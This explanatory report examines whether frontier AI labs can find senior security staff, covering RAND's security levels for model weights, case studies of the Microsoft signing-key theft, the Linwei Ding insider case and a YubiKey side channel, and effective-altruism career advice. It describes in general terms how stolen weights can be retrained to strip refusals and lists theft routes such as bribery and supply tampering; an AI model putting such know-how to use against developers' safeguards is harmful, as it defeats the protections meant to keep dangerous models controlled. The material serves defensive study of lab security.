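# The shortage of senior security experts for AI labs, and whether motivated newcomers could fill it

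## What AI labs must protect, and how staffing became a question

Frontier AI labs are companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Like other firms with valuable secrets, they employ people in information security (infosec), the work of protecting information and computer systems from unauthorised access, use, disclosure or change. Unlike most young companies, they also have to plan for attacks by foreign intelligence services. People who can defend against such attackers are scarce, and most of them have worked in security for many years. From 2019, two overlapping communities, effective altruism and AI safety, encouraged their members to become experts of this kind. Most of those members were young, and people have disagreed ever since about whether the advice made sense for them.

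### Model weights

A large AI model consists mostly of numbers called model weights. During training, the developer runs enormous amounts of data through the model, and a program gradually adjusts the weights to improve the output. The resulting weights contain what the model has learned. For a frontier model, they take up terabytes of storage, normally in a data centre.

Model weights are expensive to produce. RAND (2024), an American research organisation whose report *Securing AI Model Weights* became the standard reference on the subject, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who copies the finished weights pays none of this and, according to RAND, needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. RAND put the cost of computing power at less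 than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. Labs find the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights because many more employees have to know it, and a thief may be able to infer it from the weights anyway. The prices date from 2024, but the argument holds as long as making a model costs far more than running one.

The thief also escapes the developer's safeguards. A lab ordinarily controls a dangerous model in two ways: it trains the model to refuse certain requests, and it runs the model on its own servers, where it can watch what customers ask and cut them off. Monitoring of that sort does nothing about a copy on someone else's machines. The refusals do come along with the copy, since training put them into the weights, but whoever holds the weights can train them some more and remove the refusals. Lahav and Nevo, in *The AI Security Landscape*, a talk by two of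 the RAND report's authors, described removing many such safeguards as fairly straightforward, and concluded that a lab cannot be safe without being secure. Nor can the owner take the copy back. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day had already leaked irreversibly. (Where a developer publishes a model's weights on purpose, as some do, there is no longer any point in guarding them.)

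The ideas behind a model are worth stealing too, not just its weights. RAND concentrated on weights partly because they are easier to defend. Terabytes are hard to move unnoticed, and most employees who use a model never need to read the whole file. The ideas are far smaller. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads a cross-industry task force on lab security, pointed out that an algorithmic secret may be a couple of lines of code. In a later report on protecting such insights, RAND noted that they can leak through conversations and visible screens. Limits on network traffic cannot stop an engineer from remembering something, so part of the defence is counterintelligence, which means finding and stopping spies, including employees whom a foreign power has recruited or planted. According to The Indian Express's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*,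 the US Justice Department charged an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. Whether or not the charge is proven, a lab's security staff have to be ready for this kind of case.

### RAND's five security levels

How much protection a lab needs depends on who is trying to get in. RAND therefore defined five security levels, each by the strongest attacker a system at that level could probably withstand.

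- Level 1 should stop amateurs, including hobbyists and more experienced hackers who try the same attack on everybody.
- Level 2 should stop most professionals who are looking for easy targets and put only moderate effort into any one of them.
- Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders such as disgruntled employees.
- Level 4 should stop most standard operations by the world's leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies, the strongest of which can mount more than a hundred a year.
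- Level 5 could plausibly stop most of the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

The cost and effort rise steeply with the security level. RAND recommends two independent layers of security at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5, where the weights are also kept on a network with no outside connection except when the model is in production use. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, including exploiting unpatched software, bribery, physical break-ins and tampering with suppliers' equipment, and warned that strong defenses against one kind of attack don't make up for weak defenses against another. In 2024 it judged that level 5 was not yet attainable and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

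The upper levels of the scale are less certain than the lower ones. RAND based the scale on interviews with about thirty experts, including government specialists and senior security staff at AI companies. They largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed about levels 4 and 5. Some thought the measures for level 3 were sufficient against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Much of the relevant evidence is secret, and national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

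RAND included the capacity of the security team among its requirements. At level 1, a lab needs only basic incident response (the ability to detect, contain, investigate and recover from an intrusion). At level 2, it needs qualified people available at all times. Level 3 requires concrete experience with "advanced persistent threats" (skilled attackers, usually state-backed, who stay inside a network for months or years) and a mix of experience from leading organisations. Level 4 requires more of that experience, the ability to discover previously unknown software flaws, and enough authority that other departments cannot talk the team out of its security decisions. A lab can buy most of the other items on RAND's lists or write them into policy, but it can get experience with state attackers only from people who have it. RAND observed that even some senior security experts do not know about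 certain tools that the best-resourced states have, or assume that those tools cannot work.

### Where the labs stand

The most recent public assessment dates from December 2026, when the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of Anthropic and OpenAI. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* says the reviews placed both companies at or below level 3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied the companies' practices, told the newspaper that the two "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". The evidence for the rating is limited. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* attributes it to two unnamed people familiar with the matter and adds that Reuters could not verify the report.

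Still, the rating fits what Anthropic has said about its own security. It describes the security standard it adopted with Claude Opus 4 in 2025 as suitable against sophisticated non-state attackers, which roughly matches level 3. According to Gupta, Anthropic admitted in an August 2026 risk report that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or against state hackers using advanced methods. Anthropic added that it did not believe any leading developer had reached the necessary standard. Level 3 is supposed to cover at least some sophisticated insiders, so a lab with that gap would have trouble claiming to meet all of it.

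*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 opinion article, rates frontier companies slightly more favorably, as "broadly equivalent" to level 3. It credits Anthropic with at least one level 4 measure, a rule that only approved programs may run. It also credits the company with limiting how fast data can leave its network, though software enforces the limits and level 4 would require hardware. The two accounts differ by a fraction of a level, and both place the labs short of what RAND thought necessary against the ordinary operations of leading state attackers.

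Older estimates help show the pace. In February 2024 a former member of Anthropic's security team guessed that most labs were between levels 2 and 3. In May 2025 Thiergart thought that most were just finishing level 2 and getting solidly to level 3. She thought a few advanced labs were perhaps starting on level 4, and some others were much further behind. She stressed that this was her own estimate, since no lab publishes its level. None of these figures comes from a published audit, and they do not all cover the same companies, so they are too rough to establish a precise trend. But none of them suggests that any lab reached level 4 between early 2024 and late 2026.

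A shortage of skilled people is only one possible reason. Rosen told the *Financial Times* that stronger protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and restricting what employees can reach, which could slow the development of models. Former OpenAI staff told reporters, in an account published in The Indian Express, that colleagues had raised security concerns since before ChatGPT's release in 2022, and some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security. If that impression is right, a lab could hire excellent defenders and then overrule them. One unnamed source in the same article said that in August 2026 a senior OpenAI executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers onto security infrastructure. That suggests management can quickly find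 more people for the engineering part of the job once it decides to, though those engineers may never have dealt with a state attacker.

### The communities that took an interest

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement, begun in Britain around 2010, whose members try to do the most good they can with their money and careers. Some work on global poverty or animal welfare. Others came to think they could do the most good by reducing global catastrophic risk (GCR), the risk of worldwide harm from, for example, engineered pandemics or advanced AI. The AI safety community is a looser group of researchers, engineers, policy specialists and funders who work on the dangers of advanced AI. The two overlap a good deal, and EA was a main source of AI safety's early staff and money.

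Career advice is more central to EA than to most charitable movements. Most of its members were never going to be rich, so the most they could give was forty years of work. 80,000 Hours, one of the movement's best-known organisations, is named after the number of hours in a typical career and advises people on how to use them. Such advisers look for serious problems that few people are working on, because an additional person should make more difference there than in a crowded field.

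Lab security seemed to fit. If a thief can strip out a model's safeguards, stealing the model undoes much of the safety research the movement had been supporting, and leaves the model with someone who may well be less careful than its developer. The security teams were also small. In 2022 Anthropic's had two people, both part-time, though it grew quickly afterwards. The idea of security as a career for people worried about catastrophe had already been circulating since a 2019 post by Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser. This report uses "mission-driven entrant" for someone who takes up security work chiefly because of that worry.

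The advice was difficult for most of its audience to follow. EA grew largely through university groups and the internet, and its typical member was well educated, in their twenties or early thirties, and often still a student or only a few years into a first job. Many could program, but very few had run a security team or investigated a foreign intelligence service's intrusion into a company's network. A security director could have followed the advice by changing employers, but most of this audience would have had to start at the bottom of an unfamiliar profession.

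The question then became whether newcomers had enough time to gain experience. Somebody who took the advice in 2019, at twenty-two, would have been twenty-nine at the end of 2026, with at most seven years' experience. A student who took it in 2024 would have had about two. Thiergart's task force, a group of about forty planning for the strongest attackers, wanted American labs to have the option of level 5 security within three years of her talk in May 2025, and she thought the work needed to happen in one or two. If AI progresses more slowly, newcomers have longer to learn, and the advice looks more sensible.

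### The question as a chain of premises

The case for urging motivated newcomers into lab security rests on six claims.

1. Labs need senior people: those who can judge threats, set priorities and lead a response without supervision.
2. Ordinary hiring will not supply enough of the right ones.
3. Motivated newcomers can become senior.
4. They can do so in time, before the thefts that matter most.
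5. They are useful meanwhile.
6. No quicker source exists, such as established professionals who could be talked into changing jobs.

The following sections examine each in turn. Someone can reject one of them without rejecting the advice altogether. For instance, if beginners relieve senior staff of real work from the start, it matters less that they will need ten years to replace them. But a quicker source of experienced staff would weaken the case for newcomers even if everything claimed for them were true, because the same effort spent recruiting veterans would protect the labs sooner. The answer may also depend on who is asking. Security could well be a good career for a graduate with the right talents, even if a funder would do better to spend his money persuading a few people with twenty years' experience to move.

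## What senior security staff can do that beginners cannot

Senior staff, in the sense of the first premise, can judge threats, set priorities and lead the response to an intrusion without supervision. Judging threats means working out who might attack, what they want and how they would probably get in. Setting priorities mostly means deciding which known weaknesses to leave unfixed for now, because no team can fix them all. Leading a response means giving instructions during an intrusion, when some of what everyone believes about it will turn out to be wrong. A beginner can do parts of all three if a more experienced colleague checks the work, but a head of security usually has no such colleague.

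### Ability, years and talent

Jarrah Bloomfield's career review of information security for 80,000 Hours begins with a case that shows the difference between senior staff and beginners. In March 2016 John Podesta, the chair of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, received an email warning him that someone had his password and that he must change it. The email was a forgery designed to steal the password. A campaign aide, Charles Delavan, replied that it was "legitimate". He later said he had recognised the forgery, since the campaign was getting dozens of them, and had meant to type "illegitimate". The campaign's IT team supplied a safe link to change the password, but Podesta or one of his staff apparently clicked the link in the forged email, and Russian intelligence got a decade of his email.

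A beginner can learn in an afternoon to spot a forged email, and Delavan, by his own account, did spot this one. The campaign lacked someone who had made sure that a typing mistake could not expose ten years of correspondence, for instance by requiring a physical key as well as a password for every login. Any textbook covers physical keys, but it takes a senior person to see in advance that this account needs one more than the others do, and to get a busy campaign chair to use it.

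Years of service are a poor measure of judgement. People develop judgement by finding out whether they were right, and in security work they often can't. If a company goes three years without a known intrusion, its defences may be good, or nobody may have tried, or someone may have got in unnoticed. Its security manager gains three years of service in each case, but may not know which one happened. Someone who spends those years investigating break-ins for different clients learns from a new case every few weeks.

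A 22-year-old who wins hacking competitions is skilled but still junior. In these competitions, the organisers usually hide flaws in a computer system and teams race to find and exploit them. A lab could use this talent, because RAND's level 4 calls for a team that can discover unknown software flaws, and the winner may already be better at that than the head of security. But every puzzle in a competition has a solution, and the organisers have decided which puzzles matter. The winner has never had to choose which of two hundred real flaws to fix first, or tell a research team to stop work for a day because of evidence that might come to nothing.

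A compliance manager with 20 years' experience may never have faced a live intrusion. Their job is to show auditors, regulators and customers that a company follows a recognised security standard. After so long, they can get money out of a finance department and make people follow rules they dislike, which the competition winner can't. But they have spent those years satisfying auditors, who, unlike attackers, announce their visits and want the company to pass. Bloomfield observes that many organisations have security departments mainly for compliance, and that people in them often realise they make very little difference to actual security. This manager may be senior enough for a firm whose worst problem is losing its certification, but would need supervision in an emergency at a lab that expects attacks from foreign intelligence services.

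Hiring two people who together could find flaws and get the company to fix them would not solve the problem if neither had ever led an incident response. Seniority also depends on the attacker, so someone fully able to protect a chain of shops from criminals can still be a beginner at defending against a state.

### The head of security

The comments on Bloomfield's review, which appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2023, contain the clearest early statement of the problem. Yonatan Cale, who had spent more than six years in information security, mostly as a software developer and partly in the Israeli military, suggested that EA needed more "head of security" people. He meant someone who could tell the chief executive that stealing all of the organisation's intellectual property would currently cost about $100,000. They would also choose useful policies that don't annoy employees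 too much, find cheap ways to improve security, and hire people who understand the subject. Cale asked whether Bloomfield agreed, and said that getting more such people seemed hard.

Bloomfield agreed that people with this ability tend to be senior. He added that the industry does not have enough of them, and that the shortage is especially hard on EA because its members tend to be younger and "early to mid-career". Neither man offered figures. The review's editor was more cautious, saying that a head of security sounded plausible in many cases, but that much would depend on an organisation's size and needs. He added that organisations would want expertise at several levels. The exchange concerned EA organisations in general, many of which are far smaller than a frontier lab.

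Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser had described a similar job before this exchange. In 2019 a commenter asked them whether the people they wanted were so hard to find because they had to invent new cryptography. They said no, and that they wanted something closer to a "security officer", who could think through unfamiliar threats, including targeted attacks by states, and design partly custom systems to meet them. The officer would also find out how much inconvenience users would accept, and train them. A specialist could do some of the technical work, such as protecting an unusual arrangement of cloud servers. Zabel and Muehlhauser said they were quite uncertain about the details, but like Cale, they wanted someone who decides what the specialists should do.

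Pricing an attack, Cale's example, is partly arithmetic. An attacker will usually take the cheapest route that works, so the price of a theft is the price of that route. If breaking into a lab's network would cost $5 million and bribing an administrator $100,000, another million spent on securing the network adds nothing to the price of a theft, and the chief executive should hear about the administrator instead. Anyone can follow this reasoning once they have the two figures, but estimating them takes knowledge of what attackers have managed to do, some of it secret. The estimator will also rarely learn how far off the figures were. An experienced person's estimate may still be poor, but a beginner has hardly any basis for making one.

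Choosing policies that people will tolerate is harder to study, and Cale and Bloomfield disagreed about air gaps, which cut a network off from the outside. Cale favoured them for organisations with strong AI capabilities. Bloomfield answered that even experts in industrial control systems, where air gaps used to be common, had advised him against them. Staff need to move data, so they end up using infected USB drives that the security team does not control. He also thought AI research needed far too much outside data for air gaps to be practical. Cale replied that he had developed software on a working air-gapped network, where the computers blocked USB drives and data transfers had to follow a set procedure. He added that the aim was to make attacks very costly, since nobody could make them impossible.

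Each man had good reasons for his view, but they came from different kinds of workplace. AI researchers, unlike soldiers, can resign if the transfer procedure annoys them. The dispute still matters because RAND's level 5 involves isolating the weights for much of their life, and Thiergart listed as an open question whether a lab at that level could keep running its models for users. A student can learn both arguments in ten minutes, but deciding between them for a particular lab requires knowing how its researchers work and how they would get around the rule. A newcomer who has worked there for a year may know this better than a general.

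Of the abilities on Cale's list, hiring is the hardest for an organisation to do without, because the other appointments depend on it. People who don't understand security have trouble telling who does. Bloomfield called security expertise hard to vet, and described experienced contractors who had missed what their client was trying to protect. A weak first head of security will probably hire weak staff, and the lab's executives may not find out until there is an intrusion. One commenter in the same discussion suggested a trusted consultancy whose only job would be to help organisations choose a head of security. If it worked, a few good judges could serve many organisations, and the shortage of people with this ability would matter less.

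Cale's warning against practising attacks for years to prepare for defence is also relevant to the competition winner, though he was not certain that such practice was a mistake. Defenders have to keep the company running as well as secure, whereas attackers need only one way in and can ignore everything else about the company.

### Incident response: the stolen Microsoft key

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes in detail how experienced people handled a major intrusion. The board was a US government panel that investigated such incidents. The intruders were a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and that several sources tie to China. Starting in May 2023, they read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US Commerce Secretary and the US ambassador to China.

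Microsoft's email service admits users who present a token, a digital pass that Microsoft signs with a secret key. Storm-0558 had obtained one of these keys, made in 2016, and could sign its own tokens. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in how the service checked tokens let the group into government and company accounts too.

The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. Its security operations centre, the team that watches the network for signs of attack, had written its own alarm rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", for a log that records access to mailboxes. The team had listed which programs normally accessed the department's mailboxes and how they behaved, so that it could look into anything unusual. On 16 June the rule produced several alerts. The activity could have been normal, and the rule had raised false alarms before, but the team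 investigated anyway, contacted Microsoft the same day, and worked through a holiday weekend. By 19 June it had found that an intruder had entered six accounts, some belonging to staff preparing the Secretary of State's trip to Beijing.

The decision to take seriously an alarm that had been wrong before depended on experience. A large network produces far too many alarms for a team to investigate them all, so someone has to judge which ones deserve the effort. The Board says that the department designed its alerts from three years' experience of dealing with unusual access to mailboxes. An analyst could have learned from study alone what the log contains and how to write a rule for it, but the department's staff had to learn what normal activity looked like there by watching it.

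But once the rule existed, anyone on duty could draw on some of that experience. The Board does not give the rank of the analyst who saw the alerts, and a beginner on a team that routinely followed them up might have done just as well. The department also had the log because it had paid for a premium licence, which few if any other victims had done. The Commerce Department, which had no such licence, learned of its own intrusion from Microsoft on 23 June, more than two weeks after the intruders first got in, and without the records it could not establish everything they had done. Even a brilliant head of security would have seen little more, unless he had persuaded someone to buy the licence beforehand.

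Microsoft's side of the investigation shows why experience should not be trusted too far. Its staff first assumed that the intruders had used an ordinary method, such as a stolen password or an infected device. Past cases made this a reasonable guess, but it was wrong. The staff did not realise until 26 June, ten days after the State Department's call, that someone was signing passes with Microsoft's own key. They worked through the night and gave the incident the company's highest urgency rating the next day.

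They then drew up 46 hypotheses about how the thieves had got the key, ranging from an insider who copied it when it was made to a quantum computer that could break the encryption. For each one, a team tried to show how the theft had happened, that it could no longer happen that way, and that Microsoft would detect it if it did. A newcomer could have tested many of these hypotheses under direction, but would have struggled to write the list, because that required knowing many ways such a system can fail.

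Even so, Microsoft did not know how the thieves had got the key when the Board finished its review. In September 2023 it had said that the key most probably leaked in a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when it fails. Soon afterwards it realised that it had found no crash dump containing the key, but it did not correct the statement until March 2024.

### Counterintelligence: Linwei Ding at Google

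A dishonest employee, unlike an outside hacker, already has permission to read the company's files. Google faced this problem with Linwei Ding, a software engineer it hired in 2019 to work on the systems that run its AI data centres. Most of what follows comes from the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025). A jury later convicted Ding of the thefts, but no court has ruled on how well Google's investigators did.

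Google logged file transfers, restricted its most sensitive documents to those who needed them, and had both software and human analysts looking for suspicious behaviour. If an employee's account connected from one place while their badge registered in another, the security team was supposed to get an alert. Ding got past the monitoring by copying text from confidential files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs, and uploading them to a personal account. Prosecutors say he took more than a thousand files this way between May 2022 and May 2023. Meanwhile, a Chinese start-up offered him the post of chief technology officer and he then founded a second company himself, but he did not tell Google about either.

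On 2 December 2023, while he was in China, Ding uploaded more files to another personal account, and this time Google detected the upload. Six days later he told a Google investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his work and did not intend to leave. He signed a statement saying that he had searched his devices and accounts and deleted everything. On 14 December he booked a one-way flight to Beijing, and on 26 December he resigned.

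Google suspended Ding's access and searched his past activity only around 29 December, when it learned that he had presented himself at a Beijing investors' conference as the head of his own company. It then found the earlier year of uploads. Camera footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office on 4, 6 and 8 December, so the records placed him at work in America on the day he gave his explanation, when he was in China. The indictment mentions no location alert in his case.

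Experience was needed on 8 December, when someone had to decide whether to accept Ding's explanation or look further. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the Justice Department said that he downloaded the stolen material to his own computer less than two weeks before he left Google, so he did this after signing the statement. If Google had searched his history on the 8th, it would probably have found the earlier uploads in time to act on them.

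Much of this could go into a written procedure that a careful junior could follow. After any unauthorised upload, the investigator would search the employee's whole history, compare the badge records with the cameras, and limit the account until the search is finished. This case also happened at Google, which has one of the most experienced security departments anywhere. The indictment does not say how senior the investigator was, but working for such a department evidently does not guarantee the right decision.

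A checklist can't settle how hard to press someone who may well be innocent. Employees copy work files for many reasons, and few of those who do are likely to be thieves. A lab that treats each of them as a spy will lose good people, and the rest will stop reporting their own mistakes. Thiergart said that a very high proportion of technical staff at American labs are not US citizens, so suspicion based on nationality would fall on much of the workforce. Someone who has interviewed fifty employees about odd uploads has at least some idea of what an honest explanation sounds like, and has probably misjudged enough people not to rely on that impression.

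The courts have since struggled to decide whom Ding was working for. In January 2026 the jury convicted him of seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires that the thief knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit. In August, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence on that point and upheld the rest. The ruling described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than twelve months in prison.

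The case was still open in October 2026. The Justice Department was appealing against the loss of the espionage counts, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* says Ding was appealing against his conviction. The prosecutors had Ding's seized devices and an 11-day trial, but could not convince the judge about his purpose. Google's investigator had only a record of some uploads and an interview. Counterintelligence staff at a lab will normally have to decide what to do about a person before anyone knows who, if anyone, is behind them.

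### Hardware security: chips, firmware and keys

Hardware security is the protection of chips, firmware and physical machines from tampering and leakage. Firmware is the software inside a device that starts it up and controls its parts. Because it runs before the operating system, ordinary security programs may not detect what altered firmware is doing, and it can survive a disk wipe. A lab may run many thousands of servers, each with firmware from several suppliers in its network card, storage drives and other parts, so nobody can inspect it all. Thiergart said there was no time to move the supply chain to the United States before labs need level 5 security, so they will need other measures to compensate for equipment they can't fully trust. An engineer has to decide which parts to examine, which to isolate and which to accept, often with little information from the supplier.

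A side channel is an unintended leak through the physical behaviour of a device, such as how long it takes to do a calculation, the power it draws or the radio waves it gives off. In 2024 Thomas Roche of the French security company NinjaLab found one in the YubiKey 5, a small device that people plug into a computer to prove who they are. The device contains a secret key, and a special chip is supposed to keep anyone from reading it. To sign a message, the chip picks a random number and does a calculation with it, and one step took a slightly different time depending on the number. By recording the chip's electromagnetic emissions at close range, Roche could work out the number, and from that the secret key.

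The mathematics in the last step is standard, and a good student could do it, but finding the leak was harder. The fault was in the chip maker's cryptographic software and had gone unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 certification evaluations at the highest levels. Roche had already helped to extract a key from a Google security device in 2021. He needed that kind of experience to decide to keep examining a product that so many qualified people had passed, and to know which part of the calculation to suspect. A newcomer could have learned the general idea by studying, since cryptographers have known about timing leaks since the 1990s, but the skill also takes a laboratory and many hours of looking at noisy recordings. But the evaluators were experienced too, and they missed the leak. A specialist in such leaks also may not be able to run a security team, so a lab might do better to hire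 one for a particular job than to look for this skill in a head of security.

A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that stores secret keys and uses them internally. Other computers send it data to sign and get back the signature, but the key is never supposed to leave. It is designed to protect secrets like the signing key stolen from Microsoft. Using one still takes judgement, because an intruder who takes over a computer with permission to request signatures can get them without seeing the key. Someone has to decide which computers get that permission, what happens if the device breaks, and when to retire a key.

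Microsoft's experience shows why that last question is difficult. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that the company used to replace its consumer signing keys by hand, and infrequently. In 2021 the procedure contributed to a major cloud outage, and Microsoft stopped replacing the keys altogether. It had no automatic warning when a key grew too old, so the 2016 key, which it had meant to retire in March 2021, still worked when Storm-0558 used it two years later. Introductory courses teach engineers to replace keys regularly, but it is harder to insist on this just after a replacement has contributed to an outage, when customers are angry and the harm from an old key is only hypothetical. A junior engineer could have raised the objection, but winning the argument would have required enough standing to be heard, and probably a plan for replacing the keys without another outage.

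### What employers can check

Employers can't observe judgement directly, so they may rely on things that are easier to verify, of which certificates are the weakest evidence. Bloomfield's review says that certificates are not mandatory and mainly help people get entry-level jobs. It also says that many organisations still require a degree, although plenty of successful practitioners have none. Years of experience are easy to count but don't establish judgement, since the compliance manager has plenty of them. RAND's requirement for level 3 was better because it specified experience with advanced, usually state-backed attackers, and two years of that would help a lab more than twenty years of audits.

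A security clearance is a government's permission to see secret information, granted after a background check. It is more useful evidence than a certificate, but it is evidence of trustworthiness and reveals little about judgement. Still, people who have held a clearance in a relevant job are more likely to have seen how states really attack, since so much of that evidence is secret. Labs can't make clearance a general requirement, however, because the United States grants it almost exclusively to its own citizens. Thiergart also thought the process too slow for the AI industry.

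A better test is to ask candidates what they believed on the first day of an intrusion they handled, what they did about it, and which of their beliefs turned out to be false. The interviewer needs to know enough to follow the answers, so a lab hiring its first senior security person may have no one who can run this test. The competition winner and the compliance manager would have no intrusion to describe, but a 28-year-old who had spent four years at an incident response firm might have dozens.

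## Whether labs could simply hire experienced professionals

Large companies regularly fill senior security jobs, usually by hiring from other large companies. Anyone who urged EA members into the field therefore needed a reason why this would not work for AI labs. *Information security careers for GCR reduction*, a 2019 EA Forum post by Zabel and Muehlhauser, compared each recruit with the person who would otherwise have got the job. A mission-driven entrant changes very little if the lab would have found somebody just as good, but could do a great deal of good if the job would have stayed vacant or gone to somebody who protected the wrong things. The case for mission-driven staff depends on showing that one of the last two outcomes was likely.

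### Open Philanthropy's search

Zabel and Muehlhauser had tried to hire such a person themselves at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that was then the largest funder of EA causes. In February 2018 it began looking for a full-time information security expert to help the organisations it funded. The expert would judge which security measures were feasible and how well they would deter attackers, help grantees put them in place, and help build a field of specialists concerned with GCR. The foundation had still not found anyone when Zabel and Muehlhauser published their post in June 2019.

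Senior security people and candidates repeatedly told Open Philanthropy that it was a seller's market. A talented expert could choose among jobs that paid six or seven figures, often with a large team to manage and interesting work on a huge scale. Open Philanthropy's job carried less prestige than one at a big technology company. It also didn't match a title that other employers would recognise, which made it risky for anyone who wanted another job afterwards.

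The foundation also knew too little about the field to attract good candidates or tell them from weak ones, and it was wary of giving a newcomer sensitive information along with a list of its grantees' weaknesses. It worried that grantees who depended on its money might feel they had to work with its expert even if they had misgivings.

The post's online form for interested people showed some of this inexperience in public. One reader complained that nobody could see the form without a Google account, and expected this to deter many security experts, since they tend to care about privacy. The reader copied the questions into the comments for anyone who refused to log in.

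One failed search is weak evidence about a whole profession, and Zabel and Muehlhauser called it preliminary. They expected their grantees to have the same trouble, but several of the obstacles came from the unusual job they had designed. They explained in the comments that most security staff protect a single organisation, whereas they wanted someone to serve both the foundation and grantees with very different needs. A frontier lab can offer a recognised title, one employer to protect, a large team and some of the most interesting targets to defend. But it still has to judge candidates, and a lab hiring its first head of security may be no better at that than a foundation.

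Trust remains a problem for labs too. A candidate from the EA community has often worked with people the employer knows, who can vouch for them. But a shared concern about catastrophe is poor evidence that a candidate can be trusted, because a spy can profess it. If labs trusted members of one movement more readily than other applicants, foreign intelligence services would have a good reason to infiltrate it. In practice, labs look well beyond people they know, even for very sensitive work. OpenAI's job advertisement *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response* invited applications from anywhere in the United States for a role in catching dishonest employees.

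### Professionals who protected the wrong thing

Even if a lab can find and afford professionals, they may not understand what the lab needs from them. Bloomfield gave two examples when a reader of his career review questioned this.

In one case, a company with altruistic goals feared that an intrusion could stop it from achieving its mission, so it hired contractors to help. They recommended written security policies and began writing them. Companies often write such policies to reassure customers who want evidence of good security before they buy, and the contractors took the same approach. They told staff to follow the rules for the good of the company, and not to be the reason it lost a sale. But the company didn't want security for the sake of sales, and the appeal didn't fit its culture. Bloomfield had some sympathy for the contractors, since many companies claim to care about a mission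 more than money and few mean it.

His other example was a conversation with the chief information security officer of a large technology company. Bloomfield described the security difficulties of AI start-ups and the damage the theft of a powerful model could do to the world. The officer suggested, among other things, that the labs buy cyber insurance. Bloomfield objected that insurance would not stop a foreign state from brainwashing its citizens with a stolen language model. The officer agreed, but his or her first reaction was that nobody could sue the lab over that anyway.

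The insurance advice would be sensible for most businesses. If a theft would cost a firm $10 million and preventing it would cost $20 million, the firm does better to insure itself and accept the risk. If the same theft would also do $10 billion of damage to strangers, spending the $20 million is obviously worthwhile, but none of that damage appears in the firm's accounts. The officer had the technical skill but had spent a career counting the employer's losses and had never needed to count anyone else's. Bloomfield added that many companies and security professionals explicitly do not try to defend against states.

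Zabel and Muehlhauser had also found that experienced experts did not readily adapt their usual thinking to the foundation's somewhat different threats. They expected someone who already worried about global catastrophic risks to pay more attention to state attackers and to be more comfortable with explicit estimates of probability and cost-effectiveness. But they were comparing people of similar talent and experience, so their argument does not imply that a committed beginner would do better than an uncommitted expert.

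The two anecdotes may not prove much. Bloomfield did not say how many professionals he had dealt with who understood at once, and he allowed that other contractors might be better. The insurance story even gives some support to the case for hiring experienced professionals, because the officer accepted Bloomfield's point as soon as he made it. The contractor story is more worrying, because the contractors still got it wrong after the company had clearly explained its motives and culture to them.

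Security staff also don't decide alone which attackers to prepare for. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* set a standard, ASL-3, for protecting models with certain dangerous capabilities. The standard covered criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary insiders and states that attack many targets indiscriminately. It left out states that specifically target Anthropic, on the grounds that further testing should confirm that the model would not make them much more dangerous. According to Anthropic's published history of the policy, this version also excluded more kinds of insider than before. A head of security who prepared only for the attackers the standard covered would have been doing the job as the company defined it. One motivated by the mission might have thought it should cover more attackers, but would have had to persuade the executives to change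 it.

### Explaining the job, or sharing an expert

The reader who questioned Bloomfield thought an organisation could tell its staff or contractors what it was worried about and how its needs differed from others'. Bloomfield answered that security is hard to measure and depends on many small judgements that have to fit the mission. In his experience, contractors easily fall back on what they have always done. He thought they could do well at technical tasks that need little judgement about the mission, such as installing a security product. He did not think the difficulty was unique to security, because he recalled hearing of similar trouble with outsourced accounting.

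The reader found this helpful but drew a different conclusion. If the problem was that experts did not understand these organisations, a small consultancy could teach them. It would also help organisations manage and brief their contractors, who would do most of the security work. Relatively few people in the EA community would then need to learn security. The reader compared security to mental health, which matters a great deal to people trying to do good but is no reason for many of them to retrain as psychiatrists.

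If a few advisers could serve many organisations, that would be a strong objection to a mass appeal. Suppose fifty organisations needed help and one good adviser could look after ten of them. Five advisers would then be enough. If a movement persuaded two hundred students to enter the field, hoping they would all end up at such organisations, it would have misdirected most of them.

Open Philanthropy had already looked for roughly this kind of shared expert in 2018, without success. It had also tried a few security consultants, an approach that its staff said "hasn't met our needs so far". One commenter on the 2019 post, however, had hired consultants a couple of times and thought it no harder than hiring usually is, and expected technical specialists to be available for $200 an hour or more. Both accounts can be true, because the foundation wanted someone to decide what such specialists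 should do.

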